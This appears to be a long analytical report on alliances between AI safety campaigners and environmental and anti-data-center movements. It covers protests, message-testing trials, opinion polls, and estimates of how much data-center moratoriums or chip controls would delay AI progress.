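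Some safety campaigners now go further than Hendrycks and say they need to campaign on present harms. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, told Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people will protest about jobs, surveillance and data centers, which he considers symptoms of the same unaccountable power that could lead to a catastrophe. Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI politics, expects such a movement to drop extinction from its demands because other issues are more popular. This worries him, whereas Gebru and colleagues feared that extinction would crowd out everything else.

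### Borrowing from climate protest

AI safety advocates traditionally worked inside companies, governments and research institutes, but PauseAI chose public protest. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune (2026). Felix De Simone, an organizing director at its separate American counterpart, PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy. He said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that Exxon's record had taught climate campaigners not to trust industry, and that some safety advocates still thought of certain AI companies as the "good guys".

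In 2024 some AI safety advocates discussed presenting AI as a climate problem to use the climate movement's reach and its experience of fighting polluters. Others objected that climate change divides Americans by party, and that climate activists might feel used by people who cared little about emissions. De Simone also wants to avoid that partisan split "at all costs". PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI if they support its proposed solutions.

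PauseAI does not let members break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through the group, wanted to use civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, expelled them. In 2024 the pair founded Stop AI, which seeks a permanent ban on AI as capable as people. Morgan (2026) reports that Reichstadter went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in 2022. In September 2025 he went on another, for 30 days, outside Anthropic. Stop AI's members have also blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. They planned to argue in court that they had acted to prevent a greater harm, a defense that climate activists have tried with mixed results.

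Stop AI nearly collapsed in November 2025. Kirchner thought the group was softening its message about extinction, and he hit its new leader when the leader refused him access to the group's money. According to the leader, Kirchner said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its offices after another member warned the police. Members of Extinction Rebellion have since been mentoring Stop AI. Stop AI organizer Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group was trying to build a healthier internal culture, which Extinction Rebellion calls "regenerative". This mentoring is probably the most practical help climate activists have given the safety movement, since their own members also live with frightening predictions.

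### The London march

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a British group only a few months old, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug's founders were Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that coordinated protests against British data centers the same weekend, also supported the march.

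Transformer estimated that the crowd peaked at 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a meeting afterward, while Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, found about 100 at the opening rally. A volunteer's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), described "thousands", far more than any other count supports. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

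The organizers made separate demands. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already had. In *March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug asked the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people would decide how AI should be used. Extinction Rebellion has long demanded such assemblies on the climate. Neither demand mentioned water or emissions, although marchers often raised both with Transformer's reporter.

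The speakers were just as varied. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that people with very different worries had all concluded that AI should slow down. Irina Tavera, also of PauseAI, warned about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent of King's College London, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke mostly about corporate power and said little about AI.

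People from both camps left the protest dissatisfied. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood that he did not want to support, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* says there was too much "AI hype" and that warnings of doom are the worst possible basis for a popular front. At the meeting afterward, one table reported that all its members agreed people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

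### Humans First

In the United States, safety advocates helped create an organization that later led protests against data centers. The idea came partly from Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, who objects to transhumanism much as McKibben did in *Enough*, though for more religious reasons. Allen discussed the idea with the Center for AI Safety in 2025, and two people from the center incorporated the group that became Humans First in January 2026. The center also lent the group startup money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

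Humans First launched in March with a left wing under McCoy and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Jeremy Ornstein, who helped organize an early meeting in a New York church hall, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. A month later Humans First became a purely conservative organization under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer suggests that attacks from investors close to President Trump also contributed. The left wing was supposed to become a separate organization, but as of August the split was unfinished and McCoy had departed.

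Kremer's group then turned to data centers. In June it was planning rallies in at least 13 places to give "grassroots conservatives" a voice, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). On July 18, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Many were small, with about a dozen people in Atlanta and around 50 in California's Imperial County, where a proposed data center could take 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River.

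The organizers' demands included openness about new projects, protection of water and health, and union jobs, all of which environmental groups also want. But Kremer opposes moratoria. Many local protesters knew little about her. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, learned about Kremer's part in the January 2021 rally only from a journalist. *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, in The New Republic, describes people at the Kenilworth protest chanting "We want water, not AI!" It also reports that Kremer gives human survival as a reason for the protests. An organization that began in the AI safety movement had brought people out in 42 states, but mostly to talk about water, land and who gets to decide.

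### Six disagreements

Campaigners disagree about how capable AI is. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that "this technology threatens everybody's life". That can only be true if AI becomes extremely capable, and Gebru and colleagues complained in 2023 that such language exaggerated what AI could do. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Bernie Sanders's warnings about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". AI's progress since 2023 has largely shown that it is powerful, but it can still be unreliable. A model that proves theorems may also wrongly refuse somebody's welfare claim.

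**Economic growth.** The degrowth economist Jason Hickel wants rich countries to cut production that people don't need, presumably including much of what data centers do. William MacAskill, a philosopher influential in AI safety, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation is dangerous because a society that stops advancing could be stuck with risky technologies and no means to make them safe. Many safety campaigners therefore want to halt advanced AI but speed up most other technologies.

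*Within Bounds* rejected nuclear power as a distraction. When a speaker on the London march complained that reactors would power new data centers, Hazelden couldn't see why that was a bad thing. Environmentalists also disagree among themselves about nuclear power. Zion Lights, once a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, left the group to campaign for it.

**Future people.** Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

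10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, preventing a climate disaster that killed a billion people would be worth no more than lowering that risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, provided the survivors recovered. Gebru and colleagues dislike this way of thinking, and mock the hope of creating "trillions of digital people". Environmentalists also appeal to future generations, but usually mean people who will inherit a damaged planet rather than people who might never exist. The dispute matters less to anyone who expects a catastrophe soon. Will Fithian, a Berkeley professor, came to the San Francisco protest from his son's sixth birthday party and wondered aloud whether the boy would survive.

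Both AI safety and environmental groups face accusations about their funding. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about $4.2 million. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million by early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic. Gebru and colleagues wrote that many academics were also financially beholden to Silicon Valley. Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz, but as of August the group had not repaid its loan from the Center for AI Safety, and she would not say how large the loan was. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has done much of the reporting on these alliances. On the environmental side, the Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups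 Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* cites an advocacy group's figure of $39 million, though a grant to an organization that opposes data centers may have paid for something else.

The Sierra Club would accept data centers that met its conditions on cost, disclosure and renewable power. David Krueger, a professor who helped organize the San Francisco protest, would not, because he thinks humanity is sleepwalking toward suicide and that solar panels would not change that. If researchers instead found a way to keep superhuman AI under control, PauseAI would have what it asks for, but Earthjustice would still be in court over the turbines in Southaven. Pull the Plug might not be satisfied with either outcome, because it objects that nobody asked the public.

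### Members, access and credibility

AI safety protests have grown but are still small. Earlier American protests drew about 25 people, and a later one in San Francisco drew about 200. Hundreds came to a planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025. More than 100 spoke against the project, and almost two thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The developers later withdrew. Residents like these could enlarge the safety movement, but many may lose interest in AI once the local project is cancelled.

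PauseAI has grown but is not financially secure. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and in mid-2026 it warned that its money would run out in October.

Access to politicians has improved more clearly. Sanders met Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2026, a month before he introduced the Moratorium Act, and more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter in May asking the president to have powerful models approved before release. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing", though the newspaper added that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. A journalist later asked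 Hassabis whether he would support a pause that everyone joined, and he said "I think so". Trazzi counts that answer as a success, though Hassabis may have given it anyway.

Violence has been the most obvious threat to campaigners' credibility. In April 2026 the police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, so PauseAI had to answer questions about him. It condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks confrontational groups can help moderate ones. She cites Insulate Britain, whose unpopular road blockades drew attention to home insulation. But she warns that violence can discredit a whole movement.

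Safety advocates also worry that their allies' mistakes will damage them. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that a broad alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, and gives data centers' water use as an example. The mistakes over bottles of water and the Chilean data center suggest that he has some reason to worry. Nobody seems to have measured whether such alliances make lawmakers trust safety experts less.

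Gains or losses for environmental groups are harder to find. The biggest groups have stayed out of these alliances, and they have other partners. The AI Now Institute, for example, has joined climate, labor, immigration and child safety groups in a coalition for a "People's AI Action Plan".

Elections have divided people who agree about data centers. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. Foushee narrowly won, three weeks before Sanders announced his bill.

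## Which arguments move the public

Minh Nguyen feared that people worried about water would overwhelm the AI safety movement, assuming that water draws more people than extinction does. The evidence so far mostly supports that assumption. It comes from a few experiments, in which people read an argument and answered questions, and a larger number of opinion polls.

### Social Change Lab's trial

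In March 2026 the British research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults to test 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction caused by a superintelligence. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which made it harder to pick the best-looking result afterward. Participants read about a harm and then answered questions about their willingness to act. The group reported in Waging Nonviolence that environmental damage increased willingness to act the most and extinction the least. Job losses, the harm people most often mention unprompted, ranked well below environmental damage.

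*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives some of the scores on an index of willingness to act. The argument about the environment scored 100, job losses 58, harm to human relationships 38 and extinction 14. These are not effect sizes, and the founder doesn't explain how the researchers built the index. If zero means no effect and 100 means the effect of the best argument, the environmental argument might have made an extra 20% of people willing to act, and the extinction argument an extra 2.8%. But the scores would be the same if the figures were 2% and 0.28%, in which case neither argument would matter much.

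The middle of the ranking is probably less reliable than the top and bottom. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each argument. With groups of that size, when about a quarter of people do something, a difference between two groups has to be about 7 percentage points to be unlikely to result from chance.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a promise, but signing takes seconds, and the founder doesn't report whether people who had read about the environment signed more often. Answers given just after reading also can't show whether anyone will come to a meeting three months later. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would fail to mobilize people outside it. It had hoped to test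 Americans as well as Britons, and the results may not carry over to the United States, where the largest fights over data centers are.

Of the emotions measured, including fear and anxiety, only anger predicted willingness to act. The researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so the trial can't show that anger causes action. People who were already inclined to campaign may get angry more easily. The finding also matched what the group already believed, since it had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement in an article in Waging Nonviolence (2025).

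According to the founder, people were also more willing to act when harm was already happening, and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. A polluting data center fits this pattern well because it has an owner to be angry with and neighbors to protect. But the ranking may change with the news. Participants wrote much more about child safety in the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, was getting the most attention.

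Social Change Lab also advises movements, and in its appeal it promised consulting for at least two AI advocacy organizations and briefings for at least five large funders. Its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds campaigns against data centers. Given those ties, the group might welcome a result that favored the environmental argument. But it had presented the project as help for AI safety campaigners, many of whom were probably disappointed that the extinction argument came last.

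### Other tests of the extinction argument

An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk also did worst there, and this held in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children did best, whereas jobs were only moderately effective in the British trial.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction don't move people. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They expect steady change, so they discount a warning that AI could improve explosively. And they see no connection between the story and their own lives. The founder puts the third point differently, saying that a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue. These explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that many people don't believe the warning.

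Surveys by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, had similar results. The foundation told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. According to its founder, the foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Yet 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, so many people seem to care about human control without expecting to lose it.

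The founder also compares PauseAI's London march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition that got more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data center project in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. The petitioners also had a specific decision to influence, unlike the marchers.

The extinction argument can still persuade a smaller audience. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to get more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Legislators have staff and time for a long meeting, whereas survey participants read only a few paragraphs.

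### Why weapons alarm people more than they mobilize them

Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. This seems at first to contradict the trial, but it may be a second result from it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a large British study in which arguments about warfare and the environment both worked better than arguments about extinction.

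The two findings are compatible because feeling threatened is different from being willing to act. Someone may be terrified of a drone that chooses its own targets but see no way to stop it, since town councils don't decide which weapons armies buy. A data center does need a permit, and residents can object at the public meetings held by the officials who grant it. Recent experiments on persuasion by AI likewise found no sign that success in changing attitudes was correlated with success in changing behavior, such as getting people to sign a petition.

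In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng objects to this kind of research. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He thinks people already believe that data centers are far worse for the environment than they are. His objection doesn't cast doubt on the ranking, because the trial measured how persuasive the arguments were, and false arguments can persuade people.

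### An American experiment on AI's energy use

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested environmental messages on 2,142 Americans recruited online. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments also adopted efficiency policies and cleaner power. Others read that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Half the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

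The table shows how far each text moved answers, compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100. Parentheses mark changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Question | Hopeful text | Critical text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | (+1.8) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | (−4.2) | +5.4 |
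| Should government subsidize AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Will you use chatbots more in the next six months? | (−0.6) | −9.3 |

People who read no message leaned slightly toward thinking AI is good for the environment, with an average score of 8.5. Those who read the critical text had a clearly negative view. The text had a much smaller effect on support for regulation, perhaps because support was already fairly high, at about 42. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted that the text would increase this support, so they used a one-sided test for that question. Under the more common two-sided test, the increase would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

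People also did not distinguish between different kinds of AI. Reading about efficient buildings made them more likely to say they would pay for a chatbot, though the two have little in common. Rolnick's distinction between the AI that helps the climate and the AI that uses the most energy may therefore be hard to convey.

The critical text relied on a 2023 scenario in which using AI in every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. At about 9 billion searches a day, that comes to nearly 9 watt-hours per search, about 37 times what Google later reported for a median Gemini request. As Benford and Snow would expect, the figure could persuade people without being accurate.

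The experiment shows that one environmental message can change opinions for at least a few minutes. It can't show that environmental arguments work better than others, because no participant read about jobs or extinction. The message also covered only energy and carbon, not the water, noise and smoke that bring residents to meetings.

### What the polls found

Public opinion on data centers depends heavily on whether the question is about a nearby one. In September 2025, Heatmap found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data center near them, about as many as would oppose it. In spring 2026, Gallup found that 71% opposed an AI data center in their local area, 48% of them strongly. The questions weren't identical, so the exact change is unclear, but opinion had probably turned sharply against local data centers.

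Gallup's respondents most often gave environmental reasons for opposing data centers, including water, energy, land use, noise and air pollution. They also complained that nobody had consulted the community. The Pew Research Center, which asked about each effect separately in early 2026, found that people were much more likely to call data centers bad than good for the environment and home energy costs. They viewed the effect on local jobs more favorably.

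Opposition to data centers is lower when pollsters don't ask about building them in the respondent's neighborhood. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI companies. Less than a majority of respondents opposed data centers outright, though nearly half supported a temporary ban on building them.

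Gallup found that Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed a local data center. Democrats were more opposed to one in most 2026 polls, by around 10 to 20 points depending on the question. The parties were closer on AI in general. In 2025 Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it well, compared with 36% of Democrats, perhaps because a Republican was president.

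The parties therefore seem to differ more about data centers than about AI. One likely reason is that Americans already divide by party over the environment. If so, the argument that did best in the British trial could also be the most likely to make AI a partisan issue in the United States, though neither experiment tested this.

### Is opposition to data centers opposition to AI?

Milltown Partners found that only a small fraction of the people who oppose data centers live near one, and Axios concluded that the buildings have become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. The conclusion may be right, but the finding is weak evidence for it, because few Americans live near a data center. Suppose 5% do, and 80% of them are opposed, compared with 40% of everyone else. People living nearby would then be twice as likely to be opposed, yet more than nine in ten opponents would still live somewhere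 else. People far from any data center can also object to higher electricity bills or carbon emissions without having strong feelings about AI.

Gallup found that 53% of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed an AI data center. A nuclear accident could be far worse than anything likely to happen at a data center, so local danger can't fully explain the difference. Some of it could come from dislike of AI, and some from the fact that a power plant supplies electricity to its neighbors while a data center competes with them for it.

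Other evidence also suggests that the two kinds of opposition overlap. In the American experiment, reading about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and less inclined to use chatbots. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. But the question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about identity theft could have agreed.

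By contrast, the LessWrong founder believes residents are protesting their bills, the constant hum and the ruined landscape, not AI in the abstract. The reasons people gave Gallup support this view, as does the Howell Township meeting, where almost two thirds of the speakers mentioned water. But people don't always say at a hearing why they came. A planning board can reject a project because of its wells or noise, but usually can't reject one because AI might take people's jobs, so opponents who dislike AI have good reason to talk about water.

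A pollster could separate the two motives fairly cheaply. The pollster would describe the same building to everyone, with the same demand for power and water, but tell half the respondents that it would train AI and half that it would store hospital records. Any difference in opposition between the two groups would be due to AI.

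## Whether blocking data centers makes AI safer

When a town rejects a data center, the company may build it elsewhere and train the same model there. That outcome satisfies residents who objected to the noise but does almost nothing for people who fear that AI will kill everyone. People who work on AI safety therefore disagree about whether to support halts that other campaigners are winning on environmental grounds.

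### The case for joining the campaign

Anyone with a trained model can send it across a border in seconds, but the chips that train it need a building with land, power lines and permits. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech*, call data centers a tangible "choke point". Astra Taylor is a writer and filmmaker who co-founded the Debt Collective, and Saul Levin is an organizer whose chat group connected opponents of data centers in 40 states.

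Taylor and Levin see blocking data centers mainly as a way to gain leverage over how AI is developed. Residents without money or connections can't make Google negotiate over how it develops AI, but they can hold up a permit. Taylor and Levin quote the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." A year's delay usually costs a developer more than expensive electricity or a missing tax break, so it might accept federal rules in exchange for being allowed to build.

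Politicians and the industry have noticed. In March Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, warned the White House in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if its light regulation failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that when New York ordered its pause in July, AI advocates feared Democrats elsewhere would copy it. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that the next large state to act was Texas, where in August the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze approvals for data centers seeking to join the state's grid until officials had audited them.

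Abbott lost his seat in November to a Democrat who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, also a Republican, adopted the same demand and won. Voters decided against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures. Krueger (2026) reports these results in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* and thinks voters really want a pause on AI itself. The results show that politicians have reason to fear the issue, but ballot measures on data centers are weak evidence of what voters want done about AI models.

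The demands may nevertheless be spreading from data centers to AI itself. In September, six months after announcing the Moratorium Act, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In November, *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published on the environmental website Resilience, proposed a "Limits to AI Act" to protect humanity as well as nature. It is hard to know how much the data center campaign contributed to these proposals. Several AI executives also called for a coordinated slowdown in September, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) links the renewed interest in slowing down to warnings about rogue AI systems.

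AI safety advocates have another reason to join the opponents of data centers, who far outnumber the people who attend AI safety protests. Some advocates would rather have a say in a large movement than try to change its views. They might, for example, persuade a sympathetic county commissioner to add a clause to a data center ban barring untested AI models from the county. The clause would probably not survive a lawsuit, but it might prompt residents to ask what an untested model is.

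### How long a halt would delay AI

Masley set out much of the case against an alliance in a 2026 essay that he called speculative. He worries about advanced AI himself but suspects that the campaign against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. One reason is that most blocked projects seem to move elsewhere. A data center used for training mostly needs power and empty land, and when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it.

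Projects can also move abroad. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, gives the example of Singapore in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction in the region continued. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, though some of that money would have gone there anyway.

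A simple formula gives the rough effect of a halt that lasts one year:

hours of delay ≈ 8,760 × *s* × (1 − *r*)

A year has 8,760 hours. The variable *s* is the share of that year's worldwide growth in AI computing that the halt blocks, and *r* is the share of the blocked computing that companies build elsewhere. The formula assumes that AI progress keeps pace with growth in computing, so losing a tenth of a year's growth delays AI progress by a tenth of a year.

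A ban in a small state that would have hosted 0.1% of the growth would delay AI by 8,760 hours × 0.001, or about 9 hours, if companies rebuilt none of it elsewhere. If they rebuilt 80% of it elsewhere, the delay would be less than 2 hours. A national halt would delay AI by 4,380 hours, or six months, if companies rebuilt nothing abroad and the United States would otherwise have hosted half of the growth, a share toward the low end of what electricity forecasts imply.

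| One-year halt in | Growth blocked | Rebuilt elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state | 0.1% | None | 9 hours |
| A small state | 0.1% | 80% | 2 hours |
| An average state | 1% | None | 88 hours |
| An average state | 1% | 80% | 18 hours |
| The United States | 50% | None | 6 months |
| The United States | 50% | Half | 3 months |

Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that one state's one-year ban would probably delay AI by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. The formula gives that delay for a state with 0.06% to 0.11% of the world's growth. That share is reasonable for a small state but low for an average one, which would have 1% if the 50 states together had half the world's growth. A state with 5% could delay AI by 18 days. Narayanan may have assumed that computing accounts for only part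 of AI's progress, which would make each delay shorter than the formula gives.

The national figures fit the March 2026 LessWrong post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, which predicts that even a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only "a matter of months". The figures also explain why critics of halts seem to contradict each other. Koopman and Frazier, discussing a national halt in *The problem with pausing data centers*, write that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI". Masley, who is mostly discussing state and local halts, thinks the campaign barely slows AI.

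As more states halt data centers, a smaller share of the blocked projects should be rebuilt elsewhere. The first state to stop mostly sends its projects to its neighbors, but once many states have stopped, another halt may reduce the total built. Noah Smith, an economics writer, observes in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that bans in a few states like New York hardly mattered while developers could go to Texas. Texas then stopped approvals too. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the order could delay about 300 large projects but doesn't cover many others. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes the request in Oregon as a de facto moratorium.

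Moving also takes time. If a company rebuilds a blocked project in another state but opens it six months late, the move slows progress about half as much as a year's delay would.

### What the sum leaves out

A halt on permits takes effect slowly. A data center takes two or three years to build, so refusing permits in 2026 mostly affects the computing available in 2028 or 2029, and New York's order lets projects that already have permits continue. If the most dangerous period comes sooner, the halt will come too late.

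Developers would also keep improving AI with the computers they already have. According to the LessWrong post, they would spend the halt on better research and on building power supplies for when construction resumes. If half of AI's progress comes from better algorithms that need no extra computing, the delays would be half as long as the table shows. They would probably shrink by less than that, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms.

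Chip factories could also keep running during a halt. If companies stockpiled the chips and installed them all when the halt ended, they would recover some of the lost time at once. A reader of the post worried that dangerous systems might then appear suddenly, before anyone knew how to handle them. In that case, the delay would help only if safety researchers had used it well.

The formula also treats all computing alike, but Masley argues that a shortage would hurt inference, the work of answering users, much more than training. He says that the most advanced training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no halt that has affected one of them. Suppose a company uses 600 megawatts for inference and 300 for training, and officials block a 300-megawatt building meant to double its training. The company could still double it by moving 300 megawatts from inference. Users would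 get slower and more expensive answers, while the next model might arrive on schedule. Masley considers this a bad trade for safety because the public would have less experience of what AI can do.

The two-thirds share for inference in that example is Deloitte's projection for 2026, as quoted in Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware*. Normal Computing promotes specialized chips for inference, so it has an interest in that share looking large. The company in the example would also hesitate to drive away half of its customers, because their payments help finance the training.

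A shortage of computing power for inference could itself make AI safer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, rules on training matter less and governments need to focus on inference. An AI that can break into computer networks is more dangerous if somebody can run 10,000 copies of it. Masley's objection is therefore strongest if developers have not yet trained the dangerous models.

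### Why chips change the answer

Masley makes one exception to his doubts: he thinks a national moratorium could possibly be good if it were combined with strict export controls that keep China from catching up. Without export controls, American companies could respond to a national halt by taking their chips to the Gulf or Southeast Asia. If controls cut the share rebuilt abroad from half to a tenth, the delay from a one-year halt would rise from three months to more than five. China could still build with its own chips, which the LessWrong post describes as a serious weakness of any halt by the United States alone.

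Purser objects to the export controls in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill because they would deny American chips to countries unless they had comparable laws on jobs and electricity bills, as well as on AI safety. Purser would rather save American influence over chips for an agreement on AI safety, because that influence is slowly eroding and long-lasting controls encourage other countries to make their own chips. This is a persuasive criticism of the bill, but it doesn't rule out a halt with narrower conditions.

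Governments that can control chips may not need to block data centers. *AI breakout time* suggests strict oversight of the company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, since purchases of $400 million machines are much easier to trace than purchases of $40,000 chips. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the machines already have remote off switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Oversight of new machines would not affect chips already in use, so a pause would need separate controls on those.

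Krueger says a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough" and proposes what he and a team of researchers call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. People could keep using AI, and a smuggled chip would be useless for training a more capable model. The team calculates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Even that might not be quite enough, because if the world had 20 million powerful AI chips, up to 20,000 could remain outside government control.

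That number matters because *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that governments could probably enforce a pause only while a training run needs more than about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. That threshold might be higher if people actively hid chips. Twenty thousand missing chips would be a threat if one government or company had most of them, but much less of one if they were scattered among hundreds of smugglers.

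### Large sites are easier to watch

Masley considers it lucky that training the most advanced models takes a few gigantic campuses that give off a lot of heat. Inspectors can find them, and those in the United States are subject to American law. A halt that drove companies to smaller buildings or other countries would make development harder to monitor.

Some halts exempt smaller data centers, which could encourage developers to spread a training run over several buildings. With servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw very roughly 14 megawatts. New York's order applies only to data centers of 50 megawatts or more, so a company could put about 35,000 H100s in a 49-megawatt building without falling under it. Splitting a run this way is slower and more complicated than using a single campus, but a developer with no other choice might accept that.

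The federal bill largely avoids the problem because it covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models at scale. Its public reports and inspections would also show regulators where the computing is, so a national law could make AI easier to monitor even if separate state halts made it harder. Congress could require the reports without a halt, which would help inspectors without giving companies a reason to leave.

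### Would voters settle for a halt?

Masley also fears that a halt could take the place of rules on AI. He imagines one candidate who wants strict rules to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers, and suspects that voters would consider the second tougher on AI companies. After a legislature passes a moratorium, anyone who proposes safety tests for models is asking it for a second AI law. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoriums will work only if officials use the time to collect data and cooperate with residents and industry.

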